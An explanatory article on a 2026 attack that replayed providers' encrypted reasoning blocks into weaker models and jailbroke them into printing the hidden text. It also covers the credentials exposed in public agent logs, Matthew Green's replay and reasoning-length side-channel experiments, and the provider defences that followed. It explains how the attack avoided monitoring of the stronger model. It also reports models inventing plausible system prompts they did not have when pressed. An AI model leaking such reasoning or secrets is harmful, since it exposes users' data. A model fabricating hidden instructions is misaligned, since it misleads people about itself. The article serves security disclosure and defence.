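# The August 2026 decryption of hidden AI reasoning, and the passwords and keys it exposed

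## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, when OpenAI introduced a model named o1, the leading providers (the companies that run such models for paying customers) have trained their models to write out step-by-step working before they answer. They keep this working secret, partly because a competitor could use it to train its own model. But customers who build software on the models receive the working in encrypted form, store it without being able to read it, and send it back with their next request so that the model can continue from it.

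On 10 August 2026, eight researchers, most of them at institutes in Tübingen, Germany, published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026), which describes a way to read AI models' hidden reasoning. They took encrypted reasoning produced by strong models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sent it to a weaker model from the same provider, and induced the weaker model to write it out in plain text. They also applied the method to encrypted reasoning in 6,708 saved records of AI sessions, which other people had posted online without knowing what the reasoning contained. They recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal data. The researchers had told the providers in advance, and by August the attack no longer worked.

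The researchers got the provider's own server to decrypt the hidden reasoning, without breaking the encryption or stealing a key. Customers could not read the packages of encrypted reasoning they held, but a model needs the text in order to continue from it. Whenever a package comes back, the provider's server therefore decrypts it and puts the plain text into the model's input. The researchers chose a weaker model to receive the text and worded the request so that the model copied it into its visible answer. Panfilov and colleagues call this model a "decryption oracle", a cryptographer's term for a system that can decrypt and will give the result to an outsider who asks in the right way. Anyone with an ordinary account could have carried out the attack, without an insider, a view of the provider's servers or a copy of the model.

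Three of the eight researchers, Alexander Panfilov, David Schmotz and Ilia Shumailov, share first authorship and rolled dice to decide their order. Ameya Prabhu, Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko supervised the work. Panfilov, Schmotz, Prabhu, Geiping and Andriushchenko belong to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which led the project, and to the Tübingen AI Center. Prabhu is also at the University of Tübingen, and the other four are also at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Shumailov works at the AI Sequrity Company and Luca Beurer-Kellner at Snyk, both security firms. Joachim Schaeffer is at MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme in AI safety and is also one of Panfilov's listed affiliations. The team spent about $30,000 on access to the models.

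### Reasoning models and tokens

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Providers charge for each token a customer sends and each token the model writes.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps before its answer. Panfilov and colleagues give an example in a shorter account that Beurer-Kellner wrote up for Snyk's research site. In it, a model has to find the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The model tries small primes without success, then tries 1627, finds that the quotient is 5003 and notes that 5003 is prime. Its answer gives the factorisation and the number 5003 but leaves out the failed divisions.

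Researchers call these steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Steps that the provider withholds are hidden reasoning. The provider may instead show a reasoning summary, which is a short, readable account of the hidden text. The "thinking" that ChatGPT displays to its users is a reasoning summary, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

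Customers pay for the hidden tokens too, and the provider reports how many there were, so a customer knows the length of the hidden text but not its content. Panfilov and colleagues had no original to compare their recovered text with, but they could check that its length roughly matched the reported token count.

### APIs, and why the whole conversation travels every time

An application programming interface, or API, lets other programs use a service. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is using a finished product, but a firm that wants the same model inside its own accounting software has that software send requests to the provider's API. Each request contains the developer's standing instructions and the text the model should respond to. The response contains the model's text and some bookkeeping data, such as the token count.

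In the chat products, the provider normally keeps the hidden reasoning, but it sends API customers an encrypted copy.

The reason is that a model in an API conversation has no memory from one request to the next, and in many set-ups the provider's server does not store the conversation either. The customer's software stores it instead and resends all of it with each new request. If the customer in the example next asks whether 1627 is prime, the second request contains the first question, the first answer and the new question. Providers do offer modes in which the server stores the conversation, but Green lists several common situations in which it does not, including when a customer has chosen to have the provider retain none of their data.

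The customer's software receives the model's hidden reasoning with each answer, in an encrypted package called a reasoning block. It sends the block back with the next request, along with the rest of the conversation, because the model would otherwise lose its reasoning between one question and the next.

The customer's software therefore controls the record of the conversation. Because it assembles the entire conversation for every request, it can also assemble one that never took place and include a reasoning block from an earlier session or from a stranger's. Security researchers call resending an unaltered message where it does not belong a replay. A server could reject replayed blocks, but in July 2026 the servers of all three providers mostly accepted them, and the attack depended on this.

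### Agents and their logs

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task. Given a programming job, it reads a file, runs a command, edits something and runs the command again, sometimes for hours. Each tool result goes back to the model in a new request, and the model may write a new block of hidden reasoning each time, so one task can produce many blocks. The 6,708 public records that Panfilov and colleagues collected yielded 315,320 blocks, or about 47 per record.

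Such a record is called an agent log, also known as a trajectory or transcript. It contains the user's instructions, the model's messages, the commands and their output, and the reasoning blocks, which look like long strings of random characters.

Researchers publish session logs so that others can check their results. PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can carry out the later stages of training another model, released its raw sessions for that purpose. Long runs are also expensive to repeat, and a published log lets someone else resume the work near the end without repeating the beginning. Other logs become public when a developer uploads a project's files to a shared code repository and the log is among them. Panfilov and colleagues found their logs on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and on Hugging Face, a similar site for models and datasets. A careful publisher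 will have removed names and passwords from the readable parts, but can only delete the reasoning blocks or leave them in.

### Jailbreaks and distillation

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, mostly for dangerous or illegal material. The stronger models also refuse to disclose their hidden reasoning. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model does what it was trained to refuse.

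Refusal training is uneven across a provider's models. Panfilov and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, much easier to jailbreak than Claude Opus 4.8, a large, expensive model with strong safeguards. Their method exploits this difference by sending the request to reveal a reasoning block only to the decoder model, the weaker model that writes out the block's contents. The source model, the stronger model that produced the block, never receives such a request, so monitoring it for suspicious requests would not detect the method.

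Distillation means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. The practice is not improper in itself. Providers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that they can sell more cheaply, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. In the same announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

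Some distillation is possible with final answers alone. Hidden reasoning makes better training material because it records how the model got to the answer, including wrong turns and corrections, and a student model can learn to imitate those steps directly. This is a large part of why providers encrypt it. The August findings therefore mattered both to providers, who could lose a commercial asset, and to developers who had published logs, most of whom had probably never thought about the reasoning blocks.

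### Timeline

- 29 May 2026: Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reasoning blocks from other conversations and other accounts.
- Early July 2026: Panfilov and colleagues tested their attack on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
- 10 August 2026: they posted the paper.
- 30 September 2026: OpenAI, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, reported a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models.
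- 12 October 2026: Anthropic, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, announced new defences and estimated that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data.
- 26 October 2026: the security firm Xint disclosed a way past OpenAI's August repair, described by Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*; OpenAI had closed it three days earlier.
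- 20 November 2026: OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on its later defences and how it measures them.

These events became public in a different order from the one in which they happened. OpenAI dates the first activity in the campaign to the first week of July, about when Panfilov and colleagues were running their own tests and more than a month before their paper came out. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July alone, and had shut the operation down by 28 July. The operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and had a model write it out in another. The paper uses the same basic idea, but it came out too late to be their source. They may have taken the idea from Green's post, which had been online since May, or arrived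 at it independently. OpenAI has not said which.

According to OpenAI, the people behind this campaign also never broke the encryption, and they did not get into a database or users' saved conversations. The company linked what it called a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. As Johnson pointed out, OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution, and it was unsure whether all of the activity was connected.

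## Why hidden reasoning is sent to the customer as an encrypted block

Providers could keep hidden reasoning secret by storing it on their own servers. They send it to the customer mainly because a model that uses tools has to stop partway through its work and continue in a later request. By then, the provider may have no record of what came before.

### One block, two requests

Google's developer documentation page *Thought signatures* gives an example in which a user asks a Gemini model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if it is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. Suppose the customer is a travel firm whose app passes this message to the model.

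In the first request, the firm's software sends the user's message and descriptions of two tools, one for looking up flights and one for booking taxis. The model reasons, then writes a call to the flight tool instead of an answer. The server encrypts the reasoning into a block and returns it with the call. The firm's software stores both and looks up the flight on the firm's own systems, which list it as delayed until noon.

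In the second request, the software resends the user's message, the tool call and the block unchanged, and adds the result of the lookup. The server checks the block, decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the model's input. The model now has its earlier reasoning and the news of the delay, and it calls the taxi tool for 10 a.m. That call comes with its own block. A third request carries both blocks and the taxi confirmation, and the model writes its reply to the user.

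According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the server decrypts the block that the customer sends back to "reconstruct the original thinking for prompt construction". The customer may also receive a summary of the reasoning alongside the encrypted text, but a different model writes that summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. If the provider omits the summary and the customer puts text in its place, the server ignores that text. OpenAI and Google do not describe the decryption step, but it is safe to infer that their servers also decrypt the block, since their models could not continue from reasoning they could not read.

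The companies have different names for the block and different rules about when a customer must return it. These rules depend on turns. A turn is everything the model does between one message from the user and the next. The taxi example is a single turn, although it takes three requests.

| Provider | Name for the block | During a turn that uses tools | In later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning item | Customers should return it with the tool's result | GPT-5.6 models read earlier blocks by default; older models skip them |
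| Anthropic | Thinking block, with the encrypted text in its "signature" | Customers must return it unmodified | Opus models from 4.5 and Sonnet models from 4.6 read earlier blocks; older ones and Haiku 4.5 do not |
| Google | Thought signature | Gemini 3 requests fail without it | Returning it is optional, but answers may get worse without it |

### What the design is for

Panfilov and colleagues say the design serves three purposes. One is confidentiality, which prevents competitors from collecting the reasoning as training material and keeps any sensitive or harmful content in it out of view.

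Another reason is integrity, which means the customer cannot alter the text. A model treats the reasoning it gets back as its own, so a customer who could edit it could steer the model by rewriting its earlier conclusions. Encryption alone does not prevent this. With some methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text, so a person can change the text without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption adds a check that exposes any such change.

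The third function is statelessness, which means the server does not need to remember earlier requests. This is why the provider sends the block to the customer, since it could ensure both confidentiality and integrity by keeping the text on its own servers.

Tool use makes statelessness valuable. The tool usually runs on the customer's computers, so the model has to stop until the result arrives. A flight lookup takes a second, but a long software test or a manager's approval might take hours. If the provider stored the reasoning, it would have to keep it for every customer's unfinished tool calls and make it available to whichever machine received the next request. With the block inside the request, any of the provider's machines can continue the work. If the reasoning were discarded, the next request would include the flight lookup but not the plan for using its result.

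Some customers also do not allow the provider to keep anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention as a promise not to keep eligible API customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Hidden reasoning often restates what the customer sent, so storing it would undermine that promise. For these customers, OpenAI turns storage off in its main API even if they request it, although its separate service for saved conversations is not covered and may still keep data. The encrypted block lets the model continue earlier work without OpenAI storing anything. OpenAI automatically includes the block in the response when a customer has turned storage off or has zero data retention.

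Under this arrangement, a customer with strict privacy requirements holds the only lasting copy of the hidden reasoning about its own data but cannot read it, because the provider holds the key.

### Inside the block

As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its cryptography. What outsiders know about the format comes from examining blocks, altering them and seeing which alterations the server rejects. Panfilov and colleagues describe four parts:

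- The header is a label that can state the model, the type of block, the version of the format and which key the server used.
- The nonce, short for "number used once", is a value that should be different for every block. It ensures that the same text, encrypted twice, gives two unrelated results.
- The ciphertext is the encrypted reasoning. It gets longer when the model reasons for longer.
- The authentication tag is a short value that the server computes from the rest of the block with its secret key. When the block comes back, the server repeats the computation, and if even one bit has changed, the result no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

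The server writes all of this out in letters, digits and a few symbols, so that it can travel inside an ordinary text message.

The general scheme is authenticated encryption with associated data. Encryption takes a secret key *K*, a nonce *N*, some associated data *A* and the plain text *P*, and produces the ciphertext *C* and the tag *T*:

(*C*, *T*) = Encrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *P*)

Decryption takes *K*, *N*, *A*, *C* and *T*, and returns *P* only if all five belong to the same encryption. The associated data, *A*, is not secret, and it need not be sent with the block if the server can work it out. Suppose *A* contained the travel firm's account number. When a block came back, the server would fill in the account number of whoever had sent the request. The tag would match if the sender was the firm, but anyone else's account number would change *A* and decryption would fail.

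In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green inferred the structure of two formats. He diagrammed OpenAI's blocks by assuming they follow Fernet, a public standard for encrypted messages, and called the diagram partly a guess. A Fernet message starts with a fixed version number and the time of encryption, both of which anyone can read, followed by a random value, the ciphertext and the tag.

A block that the programmer Simon Willison published on 11 August 2026 supports the guess. Its first nine bytes decode to Fernet's version number followed by a time, 22:26 UTC that day. This confirms only the beginning of the format. If OpenAI used Fernet unchanged, its blocks had no associated data, because the standard doesn't support any. OpenAI could then have recorded the user or the conversation only inside the encrypted text.

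Anthropic's format is more elaborate, and its name, "signature", is misleading. Anyone can check a true digital signature with a public key, whereas only the holder of the secret key can check an authentication tag. Green tested a 64-byte field in the block and found no sign that it was a digital signature. He did find several unreadable fields that authenticate one another. The server rejected a block if he changed any of these fields or swapped one for its counterpart from another block, but accepted changes to everything else.

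The nonces in Anthropic's blocks are 12 bytes long, which suggested to Green that the company uses AES-GCM or a method based on ChaCha, two common kinds of authenticated encryption. He thought 12 bytes "probably a bit too short". Both methods use the key and the nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits, *S*, and combine it with the text by the operation XOR, written ⊕, which cancels out when applied twice. If two blocks ever had the same key and the same nonce, they would have the same stream:

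*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = (*P*₁ ⊕ *S*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *S*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

If two blocks are encrypted with the same key and nonce, anyone holding both can cancel out the keystream. This leaves the two texts combined, and it is often possible to work out both. With random 12-byte nonces, the chance of at least one repeat among *n* blocks is about *n*²/2⁹⁷, or roughly six in a million after a trillion blocks. That risk is small, but it grows with the square of the number of blocks encrypted under one key, and a key shared by all customers encrypts far more blocks than a key used for one. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call good nonces critical where users share a key, though their own attack did not depend on a repeated nonce.

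### What the tag does not prove

A valid tag proves that someone with the provider's key created the block and that nobody has changed it since. Panfilov and colleagues say the scheme authenticates a block's "content" but not its "context", so the tag does not prove that the person returning the block is the one who received it, or that the conversation around it is the original one.

Suppose the travel firm publishes a log of the taxi booking, and a stranger copies the first block into their own request. The server finds the right key and recomputes the tag, which matches because the stranger hasn't changed any of the inputs. It then decrypts the firm's reasoning and gives it to whichever model the stranger has chosen. The encryption has worked as designed, but to refuse the block, the server would need associated data that differed between the firm and the stranger, or some other record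 of where the block belonged.

The providers have not explained why they left this out. Panfilov and colleagues infer that they wanted blocks to be portable, so that a customer could change models mid-conversation, or the provider could redirect a request to another model, without losing the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation supports this inference, since blocks made through its own API generally also work with Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Green and Panfilov's team both suspected from their tests that there was a single key for everybody, which is also the simplest arrangement to run.

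However, a block can work across models or cloud services without working across customers. The researchers found it unclear why the providers had not added a user or conversation identifier. A user identifier seems easier to justify, because a customer who switches models or edits a conversation normally keeps the same account.

The providers have since restricted which blocks their models can read. OpenAI now removes a block from the model's input if it comes from another organisation or a stronger model. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes a block if someone has edited the conversation before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check on the preceding conversation for its newer models. Some of these models also read only blocks from the same account or a linked one.

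### Storing the reasoning or deleting it

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer a random identifier for retrieving it. A published log would then contain the identifier but not the reasoning. The drawbacks they list are extra storage, a larger database and a considerably more complex API. They also write that this would rule out replay and extraction altogether, which seems too strong. The server would still have to check who was presenting the identifier, because otherwise a stranger could use it to resume the customer's conversation. The model would also still receive the reasoning, so the customer could try to get the model to reveal it.

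OpenAI and Google already offer storage. OpenAI keeps responses made through its main API for at least 30 days by default, and a customer can continue from one by giving its identifier. A separate OpenAI service keeps whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Google recommends a newer API that stores conversations for 55 days for paying customers and one day on the free tier. Customers can opt out, but then they can't continue a conversation by identifier or leave a long task running in the background.

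Customers who rely on the provider to store responses must also follow its rules. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that OpenAI would not supply encrypted blocks for responses it had stored. That prevented the developer from moving a conversation to another project or resuming it after 30 days. Customers with zero data retention cannot use stored responses at all. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that every reasoning step in its newer API still comes with an encrypted signature, while the readable summary is optional.

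The remaining option is to delete the reasoning after each turn, without storing it or sending it out. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this, and that developers can choose it for Alibaba's recent Qwen models. The model then has to redo any reasoning it still needs from earlier turns. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which customers pay for.

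Losing the reasoning from earlier turns seems bearable in ordinary conversation. With older Claude models, the server similarly discards that reasoning even when the customer returns it. Deleting reasoning between turns is less useful for agents, because a single turn can last for hours and span many requests. Until the model has finished a task such as booking a taxi and replied to the user, its reasoning has to be kept either on the provider's servers or in the customer's files.

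## Matthew Green's finding that the blocks work outside their own conversation

In May 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor at Johns Hopkins University, found that a person could copy someone else's reasoning block into their own request and expect the server to accept it. He published the result on 29 May in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, where he called the work a hobby project and asked readers to keep their expectations low.

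Green had been connecting Claude to OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, when he got an error message that mentioned a signature in a reasoning block. He had not known that such blocks existed. He reasoned that a company would sign a model's thinking only if tampering with it could do harm, and he spent the weekend investigating what that harm might be. The work took about twenty hours and five million tokens of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran many of the experiments.

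### What the servers accepted

OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected every block whose encrypted parts Green had altered, so he tried replaying intact ones. He got no error when he resent an old block out of order in the same conversation, sent a block to a new session, or sent one from a different account.

Green also tried giving one model's block to another model. This worked with OpenAI's models, but "the Claudes got fussy", as he put it. Panfilov and colleagues got a different result in July. Every Claude model they tested could use blocks from every other, except that Claude Fable 5's blocks worked only with Claude Fable 5.

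No one has published an explanation for the difference. Anthropic may have relaxed its rules between May and July, or the two tests may have used different models, since Green does not list his. He also doesn't say whether "fussy" meant an error or a block that had no effect. Several Claude models ignore blocks from earlier turns, so a block from another model could have failed only because it came from an earlier turn.

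### The case for a single key

Green concluded from the replays between accounts that each provider was "probably using a single global key" for all its customers. If every account had its own key and the server always used the key of the account sending the request, it would compute the authentication tag for another account's block with the wrong key, and the tag would not match. Since the server accepted the block, it must have used the key that made it.

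This is an inference from behaviour, and neither company has published how it arranges its keys. A stranger could also replay blocks if every account had its own key, because a block's header can name its key and the server could look up the original owner's key without checking who was asking.

Anthropic's blocks normally work across cloud platforms, which offers some indirect support because the platforms must either share a key or be able to use one another's keys. When the blocks stopped working across platforms for a few hours on 23 January, Anthropic told customers in an incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), to stop mixing platforms until it had fixed the problem.

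The evidence on OpenAI is harder to reconcile. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM, which spreads a customer's requests over several model accounts. In February, three months before Green's post, OpenAI's server was refusing blocks that LiteLLM had sent to an account in a different organisation. According to the error message, the organisation recorded in the encrypted content did not match the one making the request. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key mid-session.

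Kankute and colleagues took this to mean that each organisation had its own key, but the wording of the error suggests otherwise. A server with the wrong key could detect only that the tag did not match. This server detected that the organisation was wrong, so it had probably read the organisation's identifier. If OpenAI's blocks follow the Fernet standard, as Green guessed, that identifier could only be inside the encrypted text, so the server must have decrypted the block before refusing it. Someone replying in the forum thread similarly argued that some layer of the encryption must be common to all customers. The refusals are therefore consistent with a single key if OpenAI also checked the organisation after decryption.

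They are harder to reconcile with Green's replays between accounts. His two OpenAI accounts may have belonged to one organisation, or OpenAI may have applied the check only to some models or removed it by May. The check did not protect customers in July, when Panfilov's team read OpenAI blocks taken from strangers' published logs.

Green thought the use of a single key mattered most for customers with zero data retention. If all their blocks depend on one key that seldom changes, anyone who obtained that key and a copy of the blocks could read every customer's reasoning. If each account had its own key, a stolen key would expose only that customer's reasoning.

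He also saw a risk for firms that build chat services on a model. If a firm's software does not properly separate what a user types from the rest of the request, a malicious user might insert their own reasoning block, with unpredictable results.

### Whether the model read the blocks

The lack of an error did not prove that a replayed block had reached the model. A server can find a block valid and still leave it out of the model's input. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, describes this for blocks from earlier turns. Green described such a block as accepted but not "semantically active", a phrase he borrowed from GPT-5.5.

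To find out, he needed the model to write something it could only have learned from the block. He had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then replayed the block into a new session on a different account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number there, although he had not asked for it in the new conversation. A nine-digit number is very unlikely to match by coincidence, so the server must have decrypted the block and the model must have read it.

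Such clear cases were rare, and most replayed blocks had no visible effect. Models varied widely in how they handled the blocks. Green ran so many experiments that Codex eventually stopped and directed him to an OpenAI page for security researchers, where he had to upload pictures of his driving licence to continue.

He then tried to turn the result into an attack. He had a model reason about sensitive secrets in one session and tried to get the model to write them out in another. He found some evidence that the secrets ended up in the blocks. But when he also told the model to keep a secret from the user, it mostly did, even after he moved the block to a new session. This may be because the hidden reasoning included the instruction along with the secret.

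Green recovered a number the model was free to mention, but could not reliably recover anything it had been told to withhold. He remained convinced that some wording would work, and said he was publishing partly so that someone else could look for it.

### What the length of the reasoning gives away

Green's second finding concerns side channels and does not depend on replays. A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes, that reveals something about the data. Hidden reasoning has at least three: the length of the block, the reported token count and the response time.

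Suppose the travel firm from the earlier example puts a staff discount code in its standing instructions and tells the model never to disclose it. Computers store such a code as bits, each either 0 or 1. A user asks the model to look at one bit of the code while reasoning, do a trivial calculation if the bit is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and give the same answer in both cases. The model can comply without writing any part of the code in its answer, but it reasons for much longer when the bit is 1, and the user can measure the difference.

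For his test, Green used the byte 0xA3 as the secret. A byte is eight bits, and 0xA3 is the number 163 in the base-16 notation that programmers use. The long calculation was a checksum, a number worked out from a longer piece of data. Green ran ten trials for each bit, 80 in all, starting from the bit with the lowest value:

| Value of the bit's position | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
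| Secret bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning the model should need | long | long | short | short | short | long | short | long |

Someone who sees only the bottom row can add the values of the positions marked "long" (1 + 2 + 32 + 128) and get 163. Green got a similar signal by measuring only the time before the model responded. An attacker could therefore do this from an ordinary chat window, without access to the blocks or the token counts.

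The repeated trials are needed because the length of a model's reasoning varies from run to run. Suppose a single trial gave the right bit 80 percent of the time and errors were independent. One trial per bit would then recover the whole byte about 17 percent of the time, since all eight bits have to be right. Taking the majority of nine trials for each bit would raise that to about 85 percent.

Repetition also makes the method slow. At ten trials per bit, a 16-character password stored as 128 bits would take 1,280 requests, and a firm that monitored its traffic might notice them. The attacker has to know roughly what to ask about, and the method fails if the model refuses to do the calculation.

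Better encryption would not help, because it would hide only a text's content, not how much work went into it. Giving every customer a separate key would not change the length of the blocks. A provider could pad all blocks to the same length, but the token bill and the response time would still show which calculations were long. This would be true even if the provider kept all reasoning on its own servers.

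As a remedy, Green suggested that the model apply a policy check before it reasons about a secret, but he acknowledged that deciding whether a request is acceptable often takes reasoning.

He next tried to use the side channel to extract the providers' confidential instructions to their models, letter by letter, with true-or-false questions. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both refused to help, so he switched to another coding tool running Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which did not refuse. He eventually concluded that the attempt failed because GPT and Claude models have no such instructions when customers use them through the API. The models nevertheless told him that they did, and invented plausible ones when he pressed them. ChatGPT and Claude's own website do use such instructions, but Green did not test them there and left the question open as a "maybe".

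The invented instructions show that a model asked for hidden text it does not have may make it up, so convincing output alone does not prove that recovered text is real. Green could check the byte and the social security number because he already knew the right answers.

### The first replies

Green reported the replays and the side channel to both companies through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results. He sent the scripts he had used, but it was too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful.

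Panfilov and colleagues later attributed Anthropic's reply to "the providers", but Green reports it only from Anthropic. OpenAI said it could not confirm the behaviour, which is different from confirming it and judging it harmless.

Green called Anthropic's decision reasonable, apart from its trust in application developers, and took the two replies as permission to publish. There was a case for that view at the time, since he had supplied all the secrets in his experiments himself and had not read a stranger's reasoning. But because one account could replay blocks from another, only the model's tendency to refuse to repeat a stranger's reasoning kept it private, and Green had tested that tendency for a single weekend.

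Green argued that if the reasoning was worth encrypting, the companies should manage their keys properly and make sure that nobody could replay a block in another session or account. Giving each account its own key, and using only the sender's key, would prevent replay across accounts but not across sessions, because a customer's sessions would all share a key. He admitted that he could not say what would go wrong if the companies ignored this advice, but thought it better to start "patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

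On 11 August, the day after Panfilov's team posted its paper, Green added a note to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* saying that a group of researchers had turned his idea into "a real working attack". They had given the blocks to a weaker model, which let them succeed where he had failed.

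## How a weaker model was made to read out a stronger model's reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues used the same kind of replay as Green, but gave each block to whichever of the provider's models could most easily be made to read it out.

### Portability across sessions, users and models

A reasoning block is portable if the server accepts it somewhere other than where it came from. In July 2026, reasoning blocks were portable across sessions, across users and, with one exception, across models. Each kind of portability gave an attacker something different.

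Portability across sessions means that a block from one conversation works in another. The attacker can therefore write everything around the block, including the developer's instructions and the earlier messages, to make the model more likely to reveal the text. Anthropic has since confirmed this, telling customers in a notice about later restrictions that a user who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to "decrypt and print its reasoning". Blocks can also be reused if the server does not check whether it has seen them before, so an attacker can send the same one fifty times and needs only one successful reply.

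Portability across users means that a block made for one customer works in another customer's account. Attackers could therefore read the reasoning in a stranger's published log, not just reasoning they had paid for themselves. Portability also helps anyone copying a model on a large scale, because they can collect blocks through one account and decode them through another if the provider bans the first. Anthropic gives this as one reason it now ties some models' blocks to an account.

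Portability across models means that a block written by one model works with another model from the same provider. An attacker can therefore pick the least resistant model that can read the block, instead of having to persuade the model that did the reasoning, which may be the provider's best-defended one.

Someone who wants to copy a model can use a single account throughout, so they need blocks to work across sessions and models but not across users. Stealing the passwords in a stranger's log also requires blocks to work across users. A check on the account alone would therefore have protected the people who published logs but done little to protect the providers' own reasoning.

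### The attack in outline

The attack took two requests. In the example from the researchers' shorter account, the first was an ordinary question to Claude Opus 4.8 about the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881, and the server returned the answer and a reasoning block. An attacker who already had a block from a published log could skip this request.

The second request, sent to Claude Haiku 4.5, contained the unaltered block and a jailbreak designed to make the model copy out the reasoning. The server accepted the block, decrypted it and put the text into Haiku's input, as it would for a customer who had switched to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation. Haiku received the text as if it were its own earlier reasoning and wrote it out as its answer. The server encrypts a model's reasoning but not its answers, so the failed divisions and the successful one came back in readable form.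 Only Haiku's training to refuse such requests could have prevented this, and it was not strong enough.

The decoder model only had to copy text that was already in its input, which is far easier than producing the reasoning, so it did not have to be good at mathematics or programming. A small model could therefore reveal the reasoning for a problem that it might not have been able to solve.

### Why the weaker models were easier to persuade

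According to Panfilov and colleagues, the models that providers build to keep costs down have weaker defences than their strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges the difference in its notice, which mentions restrictions on moving reasoning from its more advanced models to "less capable models with weaker safeguards".

Anthropic's documentation reflects some of this difference. It lists six models that may refuse a request for their internal reasoning and give "reasoning extraction" as the reason. All six are newer than Haiku 4.5, which is not on the list. The list also omits Opus 4.8, even though that model resists such requests.

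The providers have not explained why they protected their models unequally, but weaker protection for smaller models would have been reasonable if each model were considered separately. A small model can do less damage if someone jailbreaks it, and its reasoning is worth less to a competitor. Extra checks also add cost and delay, which are harder to justify for a product that customers choose because it is cheap and fast. The policy stopped being reasonable once the small model could read the large model's blocks, because the large model's reasoning was then only as well protected as the small model's.

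The attack also avoided any monitoring of the stronger model, which received only ordinary questions. If the attacker took the block from a published log, they had not used the stronger model, and the provider would have seen only the original customer's normal work.

The provider still received the second request and could have checked it for suspicious activity. To do so, it would have had to monitor a cheap model that it probably considered low-risk. Another model's block would not have been suspicious in itself, since customers do switch models. The same block arriving many times, or a reply that closely matched the decrypted reasoning, would have been a stronger sign. OpenAI's servers seem to have checked for such replies at least some of the time.

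### Which models could read which blocks

In early July 2026, the researchers found only one Claude model, Claude Fable 5, whose blocks no other model could read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of older models. All the Google Gemini models tested could read each other's blocks.

The exception for Fable 5 worked in one direction. Fable 5 could read blocks from Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, but neither of them could read its blocks. An attacker who wanted Fable 5's reasoning therefore had to jailbreak Fable 5 itself rather than a weaker model. Anthropic has not said why it treated Fable 5 differently in July, but the policy it later described, of keeping advanced models' reasoning away from weaker ones, would explain it. The exception shows that Anthropic could already restrict blocks by model before Panfilov's team published its findings.

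Anthropic's current documentation matches the July results for these models. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines can still read each other's blocks, but none of them can read Fable 5's. Haiku 4.5 can therefore still receive reasoning from Opus 4.8, the pair in the example above. The researchers could no longer carry out their attack by August, so something other than a ban on moving blocks between those two models must have stopped it.

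### The decoder models

The researchers chose one main decoder model for each provider and tested how well it could recover reasoning from several source models, including itself.

| Provider | Decoder model | Source models in the fidelity test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol |
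| Google | Gemini Robotics 1.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 |

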